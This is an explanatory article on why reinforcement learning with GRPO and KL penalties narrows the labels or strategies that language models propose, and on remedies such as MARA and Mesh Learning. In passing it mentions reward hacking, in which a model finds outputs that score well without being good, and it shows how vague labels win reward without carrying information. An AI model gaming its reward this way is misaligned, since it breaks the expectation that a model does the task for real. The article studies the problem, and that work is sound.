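# Vague and repeated labels when language models are trained by reinforcement learning to propose varied ideas

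## What a label generator is and how it is trained

A label generator is a language model, or one stage of a language model, that reads a prompt and writes a short text, called a label, to steer a longer answer. The label may name a strategy, an attribute or a theme, or give a hint. A response model then reads the prompt and the label, and either answers the prompt or acts on it over many steps. The response model can be a separate system or the same network later in its output.

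Label generators are usually built to make a model's answers more varied. Chat models that get the same open question many times tend to repeat a few answers in different words, and adding randomness to the choice of words often changes only the wording. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that different strings of tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) may express the same idea, so varying the tokens is a poor way to vary the ideas. With a label generator, the system first chooses an idea, in the form of a label, and then writes an answer based on it.

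With x for the prompt, z for the label and y for the response, the scheme has two stages:

$$z \sim \pi_{\text{label}}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{resp}}(\cdot \mid x, z)$$

Here π stands for a model's probabilities over the texts it could write, and ~ for a random draw from them. The label generator draws z after reading x, and the response model draws y after reading both. Adding up over all possible labels gives the chance of any particular response:

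$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_{\text{label}}(z \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{resp}}(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum shows that the scheme works only if labels differ in meaning and responses depend on the labels. If the generator puts nearly all its probability on labels that mean the same thing, the responses cover one idea. If the response model writes much the same text whatever z is, varied labels don't make the responses more varied.

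Researchers have used the scheme in at least four settings. For agents, *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a model write one strategy at the start of a task and then choose every action with that strategy in its context. For mathematics, *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write hints and another to solve the problem using a hint. For creative answers, *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a short "primer" for a response model whose weights stay frozen. For stories, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) has a model write tags, such as a location in Baghdad, before the story. This model learns by imitating annotated examples, not by reinforcement learning.

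In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) want each strategy to map to "a specific and non-overlapping distribution of actions". This is a good standard for labels, which fail it if they are vague or repeat a concept.

### Reinforcement learning, GRPO and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training by imitation raises the probability of supplied texts. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The scoring rule may check an answer against a known solution or use another model to grade quality.

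A label generator is usually rewarded indirectly. The response model writes one or more responses under a label, the scorer grades them, and the label receives the average grade or some other summary. The generator therefore learns what makes a good label only from the scores of the responses written under it.

A raw reward is hard to use by itself, because 0.6 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without the critic. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, calls them a group, and compares each with the rest. The comparison is the advantage:

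$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is the size of the group and r_i the reward of output i. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used 64 outputs per question. Four are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose the prompt is "ways to cut city traffic", and the labels earn these invented rewards:

| Label | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
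| Charge drivers to enter the centre | 0.9 | +0.5 | +1.67 |
| Give buses their own lanes | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| Stagger school start times | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| Move deliveries to the night | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.00 |

The mean is 0.4. The squared differences are 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. This calculation divides by the group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by one less than the group size gets 0.346 instead, which lowers the top advantage to +1.44 but doesn't change the signs or order of the advantages.

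Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, so the update makes the words of "Charge drivers to enter the centre" more probable for this prompt and the words of the other three outputs less probable. The bus lane output becomes less probable even though it earned a reward of 0.3, because the group's average was 0.4.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.09, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01 give exactly the advantages in the table, so a tiny difference between labels can affect training as much as a real difference in quality. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it (a rollout is one sampled output). The version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026)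 includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero in that case. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

Two brakes act on the update. One is clipping. GRPO tracks the ratio of an output's new probability to the probability it had when the model sampled it, and once that ratio has moved past a set band in the direction the advantage favours, further movement brings no gain. The other brake is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Before training starts, the developers freeze a copy of the model. This copy is the reference model, and the trained model pays for moving its probabilities away from it. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the cost for each token as

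$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where π_ref and π_θ are the probabilities that the reference model and the trained model give to the token. The cost is zero where the two agree. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the ratio is 0.2 and the cost is about 0.81. The weight on the penalty in those runs was 0.04, so the charge comes to about 0.03.

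The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. Developers can subtract it from the reward, which was the standard practice in training on human preferences, or include it directly in the training objective, as GRPO does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes both methods. With GRPO's method, the advantages compare only rewards. Some recent projects omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). When the penalty is used, it depends only on the trained model's distance from the reference model, so if the reference model already favours a few ideas, the penalty will keep the trained model close to them.

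### Two ways to fail at one prompt

For the traffic prompt used earlier, a label generator might produce either of these two sets of eight labels after some training. Both sets are made up for illustration.

| Vague labels | One repeated concept |
|---|---|
| A creative approach | A congestion charge for the centre |
| An innovative solution | Tolls on the inner ring road |
| Look at it from several angles | A fee for every mile driven |
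| A data-driven plan | Higher prices for driving at rush hour |
| Bring in the stakeholders | A levy on cars that enter downtown |
| A holistic strategy | Road fees that change with demand |
| Combine quick wins with long-term measures | Bill commuters by time of day |
| Learn from what works elsewhere | Rush-hour permits sold at auction |

Almost any label here would seem acceptable on its own. "Combine quick wins with long-term measures" is sensible advice about traffic, but also about a school's reading scores or a bakery's falling sales. Moving the label to other prompts shows how vague it is. It gives the response model almost no information, so the model writes roughly what it would have written without a label.

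The labels in the right-hand column have the opposite character. Each is concrete, belongs to this prompt and would change the response. "Tolls on the inner ring road" is a perfectly good label, and the trouble is the seven beside it. A reader who saw only that one would have no grounds for complaint. (How many ideas the column holds is itself a judgement. An auction of permits is arguably a scheme of its own, and a transport economist might count two concepts where a newspaper reader counts one.)

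A test for one fault can easily miss the other. The road-pricing set will pass if the only check is that labels are specific. A check that labels differ from each other may well pass the vague set, since "bring in the stakeholders" and "a data-driven plan" mean different things. The final responses can still be similar. If the response model tends to write about congestion charges by default, eight vague labels will produce eight essays on congestion charges.

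Plain GRPO does not penalize the repetition either. If "Tolls on the inner ring road" replaces night deliveries in the four-label example and earns 0.9, the same as the other road-pricing label, the rewards are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Both road-pricing labels get an advantage of +1, and bus lanes and school hours get −1. The advantage depends only on the rewards, so the two road-pricing labels lose nothing for being the same idea.

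### Lighthouses

Language models also repeat concepts when they write full stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sampled 20,000 stories from four current models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. They used five prompts that asked for little more than "write a story", 1,000 times per prompt and model. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3%. Hamilton and Mimno counted words in finished stories rather than labels, but a label generator for fiction would propose the same kinds of attributes, such as settings, names and professions. The favourite names differ by model (Elias appears mostly in stories from Google's model, Mara in those from OpenAI's), but the lighthouse is common to all four. A single story about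 a lighthouse keeper is fine, so the problem is visible only across many stories.

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the word "lighthouse", starting with published fiction. The word appears about 3,005 times per million words in the generated stories and 5.5 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary English novels. It was no more common in web text. They then searched the training data of OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute publishes, and found the 11 words somewhat concentrated in the data for post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Even there, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% in the examples for imitation to 8.0% in the pairs of better and worse answers that teach preferences and 10.9% in the material for reinforcement learning.

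Lighthouse stories make up one in nine stories at the post-training stage where they are most common, which does not by itself explain why they make up nearly nine in ten of the stories the models generate. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and that mild tales of lighthouse keepers remain. They defer testing this to later work. They also traced the training data of only one of the four models, and nobody retrained a model without the lighthouse stories to see whether the pattern would disappear.

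This pattern is generally called mode collapse, meaning that a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable ones. It is easily confused with model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines as the decline of generative models over successive generations as each one trains on more text or images that earlier models produced. *Position* (2025) counts at least eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, one of which is sometimes called mode collapse. In both problems, common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear, but the causes differ. Model collapse requires a chain of models trained on earlier models' output, whereas a label generator can narrow to road pricing within a single training run because road pricing scored well. A team that then trains its next generator on those labels risks both problems.

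## Why reward training settles on a few concepts

In its plainest form, reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, which is the average score over everything the model might write. For a label generator and one prompt, this is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z)\, r(z)$$

where π(z) is the probability of label z and r(z) is the average reward of the responses that follow it. Each label adds its own probability times its own reward, and no term compares one label with another. If congestion charges and bus lanes both earn 0.9, a generator that always proposes a charge scores 0.9, and so does one that alternates between the two. If charges earn 0.91, the best possible generator proposes nothing else. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that plain reward maximisation "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse".

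### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty gives training a reason to keep other labels. With β for the weight of the penalty, the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z)\, r(z) - \beta \sum_z \pi(z) \log \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out which generator maximises it. Since r(z) equals β log exp(r(z)/β), the two sums merge into one:

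$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_z \pi(z) \log \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, \exp(r(z)/\beta)}$$

The quantities under the fraction bar do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(z)}{\beta}\right), \qquad J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is fixed for the prompt. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best generator is π\*. The same identity, which also appears in *GIST* (2026), shows that any other generator falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from π\*.

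Z cancels when one label's probability is divided by another's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula also holds for whole concepts if every wording of a concept earns the same reward, because a concept's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings.

Suppose the reference model answers the traffic prompt with some form of congestion charge 30% of the time and some form of bus lane 5% of the time. Both receive a reward of 1, and the other 65% of its labels receive 0. At β = 0.01, the exponential almost eliminates the zero-reward labels, and the two rewarded concepts keep their original ratio of 6 to 1. Congestion charges end at 86% and bus lanes at 14%. Bus lanes have become more common, but a set of eight labels will contain about seven congestion charges. Changing β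 does not alter the 6 to 1 ratio, because the two rewards are equal and the exponential factor in the ratio is therefore always 1.

Unequal rewards have a much larger effect. If two labels are equally probable under the reference model, but one earns 0.9 and the other 0.8, then at β = 0.01 the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward label by exp(10), about 22,000. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, the factor exceeds 10⁴³. The gap may reflect only a grader's mild preference for one kind of essay, but the optimal policy still almost never produces the other label.

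*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty "prevents mode collapse" because the optimum gives every option the reference model can produce a probability above zero. That is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but a team that samples eight labels per prompt will almost never see a label with a probability of 1 in 22,000.

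GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. When that deviation is 0.3, a reward gap of 0.1 becomes an advantage gap of 0.33, so a given KL coefficient β restrains the update less than it would without the division.

### What small groups miss

The optimum is where training would end with perfect information, but GRPO updates the model using only the labels sampled in each group. A label with a probability of 2% is absent from about 85% of groups of eight (0.98⁸), 52% of groups of 32 and 27% of groups of 64. An update cannot reinforce an absent label, and as the sampled labels gain probability, the absent ones usually lose some.

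*F-GRPO* (2026) measured how much GRPO training lowered the probability of a fixed set of correct mathematical solutions that Qwen2.5-7B already rated as unlikely before training. The probability of these full solutions fell least with groups of two outputs, most with groups of eight, and by an amount in between with groups of 32. A somewhat larger group therefore does not always preserve unlikely solutions better. Groups of two probably had the smallest effect because both outputs often earn the same reward, in which case GRPO makes no update. On mathematics, the paper's modified GRPO with groups of eight scored 70.3% on pass@256, the share of problems that at least one of 256 attempts solves, roughly matching ordinary GRPO with groups of 32 (70.1%).

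Chance also shifts the relative odds of equally good labels. One group of outputs may happen to include three about bus lanes, and the next none. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likens this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads or dies out by luck. It finds that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so increasing the group from eight outputs to 32 halves them. According to the analysis in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO preserves the relative odds of correct answers on average but does not restore them after drift shifts them.

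Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, think the pressure is systematic. In their model each outcome has one adjustable score, and training on expected reward changes the log of the odds between outcomes i and j at the rate

$$p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage before any division by the standard deviation. In the traffic example the mean reward is 0.35, so both good concepts have an advantage of 0.65. Congestion charges get a push of 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195 and bus lanes 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.033, and the ratio climbs above 6 to 1 although the rewards are equal. The climb slows as the worthless labels disappear, because the advantage of the good ones then approaches zero.

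The proposed remedy divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. If six of eight labels name congestion charges and two name bus lanes, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for a congestion charge and 4 for a bus lane. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, GRPO settled on one of them, while the corrected version found them all and reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The calculation requires a way to tell when two outcomes are the same. Grid coordinates can be compared exactly, but someone has to judge which labels express the same idea in different words.

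### Is the divergence at fault, or the target?

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, accept the formula for the optimum but blame the loss of variety on the divergence that training uses to approach it. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a small β, the optimum is close to the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. In the traffic example, this gives 86% congestion charges and 14% bus lanes, which keeps both ideas.

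A KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π\*), which averages over what the trained model writes. Omitting bus lanes entirely therefore has little effect on it. The omission gives a reverse KL of log(7/6), about 0.15, and at β = 0.01 the objective falls by only 0.0015. The forward KL, KL(π\*‖π), averages over the target and is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the target could produce. Textbooks call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering".

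Kruszewski and colleagues train towards the filtered target with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL (α near 0) to reverse KL (α near 1). Apart from a cap on large values, each output's score is

$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1$$

where p is the filtered target. Suppose the generator has let bus lanes fall to 1% and raised congestion charges to 99%. At α = 0.25 a bus lane scores about +6.4 and a congestion charge −0.1, so training brings the neglected idea back. At α = 0.999 both score almost exactly zero and a wrong answer scores −1, which leaves little besides the distinction between right and wrong.

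Their experiment used full proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. GRPO without a KL penalty solved far more problems than the untrained prover on a single attempt, but by 16 attempts the untrained prover solved more. On one problem they inspected, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. Training with α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of any method in the comparison, while α = 0.999 matched ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts and usually kept more coverage. The evidence comes from one prover and one kind of task. The method also needs a yes-or-no filter, which for a story label generator would have to come from a quality threshold.

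GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the textbook account. The reverse KL ignores parts of a target when the model is too simple to fit all of it, as when a single bell curve has to cover two peaks. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly can do so under either divergence. They also derive the optimum for reward training with a forward KL penalty:

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

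Here Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two labels with equal rewards have equal denominators, so this penalty also leaves the ratio of their probabilities at 6 to 1. They note that GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty may in practice push towards the forward version anyway. They think the common settings specify a narrow optimum, so a better optimiser would only get closer to it.

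Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. For Kruszewski and colleagues, a model preserves its diversity if it keeps the original odds among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to have a high probability, so they would consider odds of 6 to 1 poor and 600 to 1 a failure. For a label generator, GX-Chen and colleagues' standard is usually more suitable, because the labels are often meant to overcome the reference model's habits.

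Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum becomes flat. It picks as an anchor the output that the reference model finds most likely among those above a quality threshold. Every other output above the threshold then receives

$$\bar r(y) = r(\text{anchor}) + \beta \left( \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{anchor}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \right)$$

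If each of the two traffic concepts had a single wording, the bus lane would gain 0.01 × log 6, or 0.018, at β = 0.01, and the optimum would give both labels the same probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this on a small task. A 3-billion-parameter model had to write either "1" or "2" and received a reward of 1 for either. With the ordinary KL penalty, at β values from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run settled on a single answer. Most settled on "1", which the starting model was more likely to write. The static optimum cannot explain a run that settles on the less likely answer, so sampling drift probably played a part too. Many MARA runs stayed close to an even split between the two answers.

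On open-ended chat questions, the gain was smaller. Full responses from GRPO fell into 3.96 distinct classes on average, compared with 4.14 and 4.62 for two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA's responses were no more diverse than GRPO's when measured by embeddings. On a drug design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they were no more varied in structure.

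MARA's formula evens out the probabilities of texts, which is a weakness for labels because many texts can express the same concept. If seven wordings of road pricing and one of bus lanes pass the threshold, the ideal MARA generator proposes road pricing seven times out of eight.

### Strategy collapse

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, connect narrowing to a failure in which a model's accuracy rises for much of a training run and then suddenly falls. They group two outputs into one strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if updates from the remaining outputs affect both similarly. On mathematics problems, these groups largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

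Under their main theorem, GRPO and two related methods, DAPO and GSPO, will with high probability put nearly all of a prompt's probability on one strategy. The theorem assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1 and that training follows plain gradient descent. It also assumes that the output length is far below 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and that the cube of the length is far above 1/η. At a learning rate of one in a million, outputs must therefore be much longer than 100 tokens. The theorem doesn't cover a ten-token label on its own, but it can cover a label together with a long response.

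A companion theorem shows that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across varied problems. If training keeps removing strategies, the model eventually falls below this minimum, and Huang and colleagues attribute the sudden fall to this shortage. The argument holds only if different questions rarely have the same answer. Multiple-choice tests with four options don't meet this condition, and Huang and colleagues accept that a model may concentrate on one strategy without losing accuracy on GPQA, a science test of this kind.

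For early warning they propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index, or MEI:

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\| \sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i \right\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \left\| v_i \right\|^2}$$

Each v describes how the log-probability of output i would respond to small changes in the model's raw token scores. For a group of 16 outputs, the index is about 1 if the v's are unrelated and 16 if they are identical. Huang and colleagues used two models that had not yet gone through this training to set a warning threshold of 1.013, three standard deviations above normal. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early, well before accuracy fell. Because the threshold is so close to the baseline, it would need to be recalibrated for short labels, which may share much of their wording from the start.

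They also prove that a fixed penalty based on KL divergence or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence can fail. Once the reward gap between the best strategy and the runner-up is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best strategy. The factor of 22,000 is an example. For any given gap, however, a large enough β keeps a non-negligible probability on the runner-up, so the theorem does not show that every penalty fails.

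Mesh Learning, the proposed remedy, comes close to a label generator. Before training, a "coach" model writes four strategies for each problem, each naming a method without doing any of the calculation. The trained model produces a separate batch of solutions under each strategy, and its loss excludes the coach's words. An extra term compares how much the correct solutions under each strategy have gained in probability since the start of training, then slows the fastest gains and speeds up the slowest. At test time, the model proposes its own strategy without the coach.

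With Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, while the best competing method scored 43.3%. The difference is four of the competition's 30 problems. With the same model, its lead on the other benchmarks was 2.1 to 5.0 percentage points, and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its lead was 1.6 to 3.4 points.

An ablation is more relevant to label generators, because it shows that supplying varied labels was not enough when the reward could still favour one of them. Adding the coach's strategies without the balancing term left GRPO at 43.3% on AIME 2026 and lowered DAPO from 43.3% to 36.6%. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show how varied the model's own proposals are once the coach is removed.

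### Narrowing at other stages and on other prompts

This theory starts from the reference model's probabilities, but the reference model's outputs may have become less diverse long before reinforcement learning begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed diversity through the published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the distance between the embeddings of the final answers. In the table, preference training means DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A preference for familiar text in those pairs may itself favour common ideas. The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity.

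| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On average, then, reinforcement learning reduced diversity the least, but its effect varied widely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct version, yet it increased diversity on most tasks for the Think version. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had already lost so much diversity that it had room to recover. They attribute much of the difference between the models at the imitation stage to the Think model having imitated just two teacher models, while the Instruct model's examples came from more sources. The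 comparison is confounded, because the Instruct model started from the Think model's imitation checkpoint.

Some of the drop in diversity was harmless, since a model that stops making varied mistakes also becomes less diverse. Counting only correct answers left 38% of the drop on MBPP, a coding test, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

RL-Zero's 93% does not show that reinforcement learning preserves variety either. Its rewards came mainly from tasks such as mathematics and code. On creative writing it kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. A reward for good stories might have narrowed them. A label generator's variety should be measured before the first reward update, because if earlier training has already turned 6 to 1 into 60 to 1, the KL penalty will pull the model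 toward 60 to 1.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's output on prompts where the model earns no reward. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the distinct final answers that two models gave to mathematics problems during training, and compared the counts with those from an equal number of samples from the untrained models. On problems it had never solved, the trained model gave fewer different answers than the untrained one. Every answer to such a problem earns zero reward, so its groups have no advantage to learn from, and the narrowing must come from updates on other problems, which change the same weights. By the end of training, the trained models had solved fewer of the training problems than the untrained models had with the same number of samples.

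Song and colleagues counted answers to mathematics problems, and labels may behave differently. If labels behave the same way, a generator that learns to propose road pricing for traffic could also propose less varied ideas for housing. A test on prompts outside the training set would reveal this loss of variety, which might not appear in a test on the rewarded prompts alone.

### What a larger β or an entropy bonus can do

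Raising β is the simplest countermeasure. The table gives the odds at the optimum between congestion charges and bus lanes, which have probabilities of 30% and 5% in the reference model.

| β | Equal rewards | Bus lanes earn 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 to 1 for charges | 3,700 to 1 for bus lanes |
| 0.04 | 6 to 1 for charges | 2 to 1 for bus lanes |
| 0.056 | 6 to 1 for charges | even |
| 0.1 | 6 to 1 for charges | 2.2 to 1 for charges |
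| 1 | 6 to 1 for charges | 5.4 to 1 for charges |

A larger β keeps small reward gaps from concentrating nearly all the probability on one label. It also pulls the odds back after sampling drift moves them, which an objective with no penalty cannot do. In the Lean experiments, GRPO with β = 0.1 improved on single attempts and kept roughly the untrained prover's coverage, while GRPO with no penalty lost coverage. But when the rewards are equal, no value of β raises the odds of bus lanes above the reference model's. A very large β also preserves bad labels. In the earlier example, where 65% of the reference model's labels earn nothing, β = 1 would leave the generator proposing such labels 41% of the time.

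An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, without regard to the reference model. If η is now the weight of this bonus, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(z) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(z)}{\beta+\eta}\right)$$

With both weights at 0.01 and one wording per concept, odds of 6 to 1 shrink to about 2.4 to 1, the square root of 6. The bonus can therefore correct the reference model's bias toward some concepts, which β cannot. It does less to offset unequal rewards, since a reward gap of 0.1 still multiplies the odds by about 150.

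The entropy bonus has often worked poorly on long outputs. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a weight of 0.005 made a mathematics model's entropy rise uncontrollably by step 40, while 0.001 did not. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), no constant weight stays safe, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes adjusting the weight automatically and computing the entropy over a smaller set of tokens.

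Output length is a large part of the problem. *TRE* (2026) explains that a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000, nearly all of them wrong, and the bonus makes these wrong tokens more likely. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being nonsense, a ten-token label has a 1% chance of containing at least one nonsense token, and a 1,000-token response has a 63% chance. In the paper's tests, the mildest bonus helped when outputs were limited to 32 tokens but not at 512. This suggests that applying the bonus only to the label's tokens would be safer than applying it to the whole response, though the paper did not test label generators.

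Even a stable entropy bonus rewards varied wording whether or not the ideas differ. A generator that picks evenly among eight wordings of the same idea, such as a congestion charge, has an entropy of log 8, the same as one that picks evenly among eight different ideas. To prefer the second generator, the reward or the sampling method has to compare what the labels mean.

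## Why vague labels earn reward, and how to make a label informative

When a label is vague, the response model gives its default answer, which is usually good. Earlier training has shaped its default essay on city traffic, for example, to please graders. A specific label leads the model to write something different. This sometimes improves the essay, but at other times the idea fits the prompt badly or the model develops it poorly.

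Suppose "a creative approach" always leads to responses that score 0.8, while responses under "move deliveries to the night" score 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Which label earns more depends on how the reward summarises its responses:

| Summary | Vague label | Specific label |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Expected best of two | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected best of four | 0.8 | 0.875 |
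| Expected best of eight | 0.8 | 0.898 |

Under the specific label, the best of four responses is 0.5 only if all four turn out badly, which has a 1 in 16 chance. The expected best is therefore 15/16 × 0.9 + 1/16 × 0.5, or 0.875.

A generator that learns from the mean will learn to write the vague label. The gap is only 0.1, but under a weak KL penalty that is enough to make the specific label extremely rare. Subtracting the score that the response model gets without a label doesn't help. The vague label would then earn 0 and the specific one −0.1, but GRPO compares labels for the same prompt, so subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

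The vague label is better when each user receives a single response, because it scores 0.8 and the specific label averages 0.7. The specific label is worth more when a system draws at least three responses under it and a reliable scorer picks the best. StraTA, the agent method described earlier, scores a strategy by its best rollouts. This kind of scoring also rewards noise in the grading. If every response under a label deserves 0.7 and the grader adds or subtracts 0.2 at random, the scores are 0.9 or 0.5 and the best of four averages 0.875, as with the specific label.

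The same pattern appears in measurements of full mathematical solutions. Qu and colleagues tested a small solver that they had trained without hints. On AIME 2025 it got 37.9% right with no hint, 34.9% on average over four hints per problem, and 39.8% with whichever of the four hints worked best. A hint generator rewarded for that solver's average would have done better to write nothing. (Part of the rise from 34.9% to 39.8% is luck, since the best hint was known only after the scores were in.)

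Vague labels have this advantage only where the default response is good. If the response model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, a vague label also earns an average reward of about 0.05, and a specific hint that raises the rate to 20% has both a higher mean and a higher maximum. Labels for essays and stories are therefore more prone to this problem than hints for difficult mathematics.

### One phrase, many prompts

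Because "a creative approach" suits nearly every prompt in the training set, nearly every prompt can reinforce the same three words.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, worked out how this kind of pooling can make a model collapse. The model trains without an answer key by sampling several answers to a problem and receiving a reward for those that match the majority. It can end up giving the same answer to every problem, and earlier experiments had found that this happens with large training sets but not with small ones.

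In Ding's model, each of N problems has two possible answers. The log-odds of one answer over the other are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where u_i is a parameter that affects only problem i, v is a parameter that affects all of them, and λ sets how strongly v acts. On average, training moves the log-odds at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_j F(z_j)$$

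Here η is the step size and F is the push that a problem's own samples produce. With three samples per problem, F = p(1−p)(2p−1), where p is the probability of the first answer. The push is zero when p is 50% and otherwise raises the probability of whichever answer is already more likely.

The first term shrinks as the training set grows because each problem supplies 1/N of the training signal, but the second, shared term does not, because v collects the signal from every problem. With λ = 0.1 and all problems pushing in the same direction, the two terms are equal at 100 problems, and the second is ten times as large as the first at 1,000.

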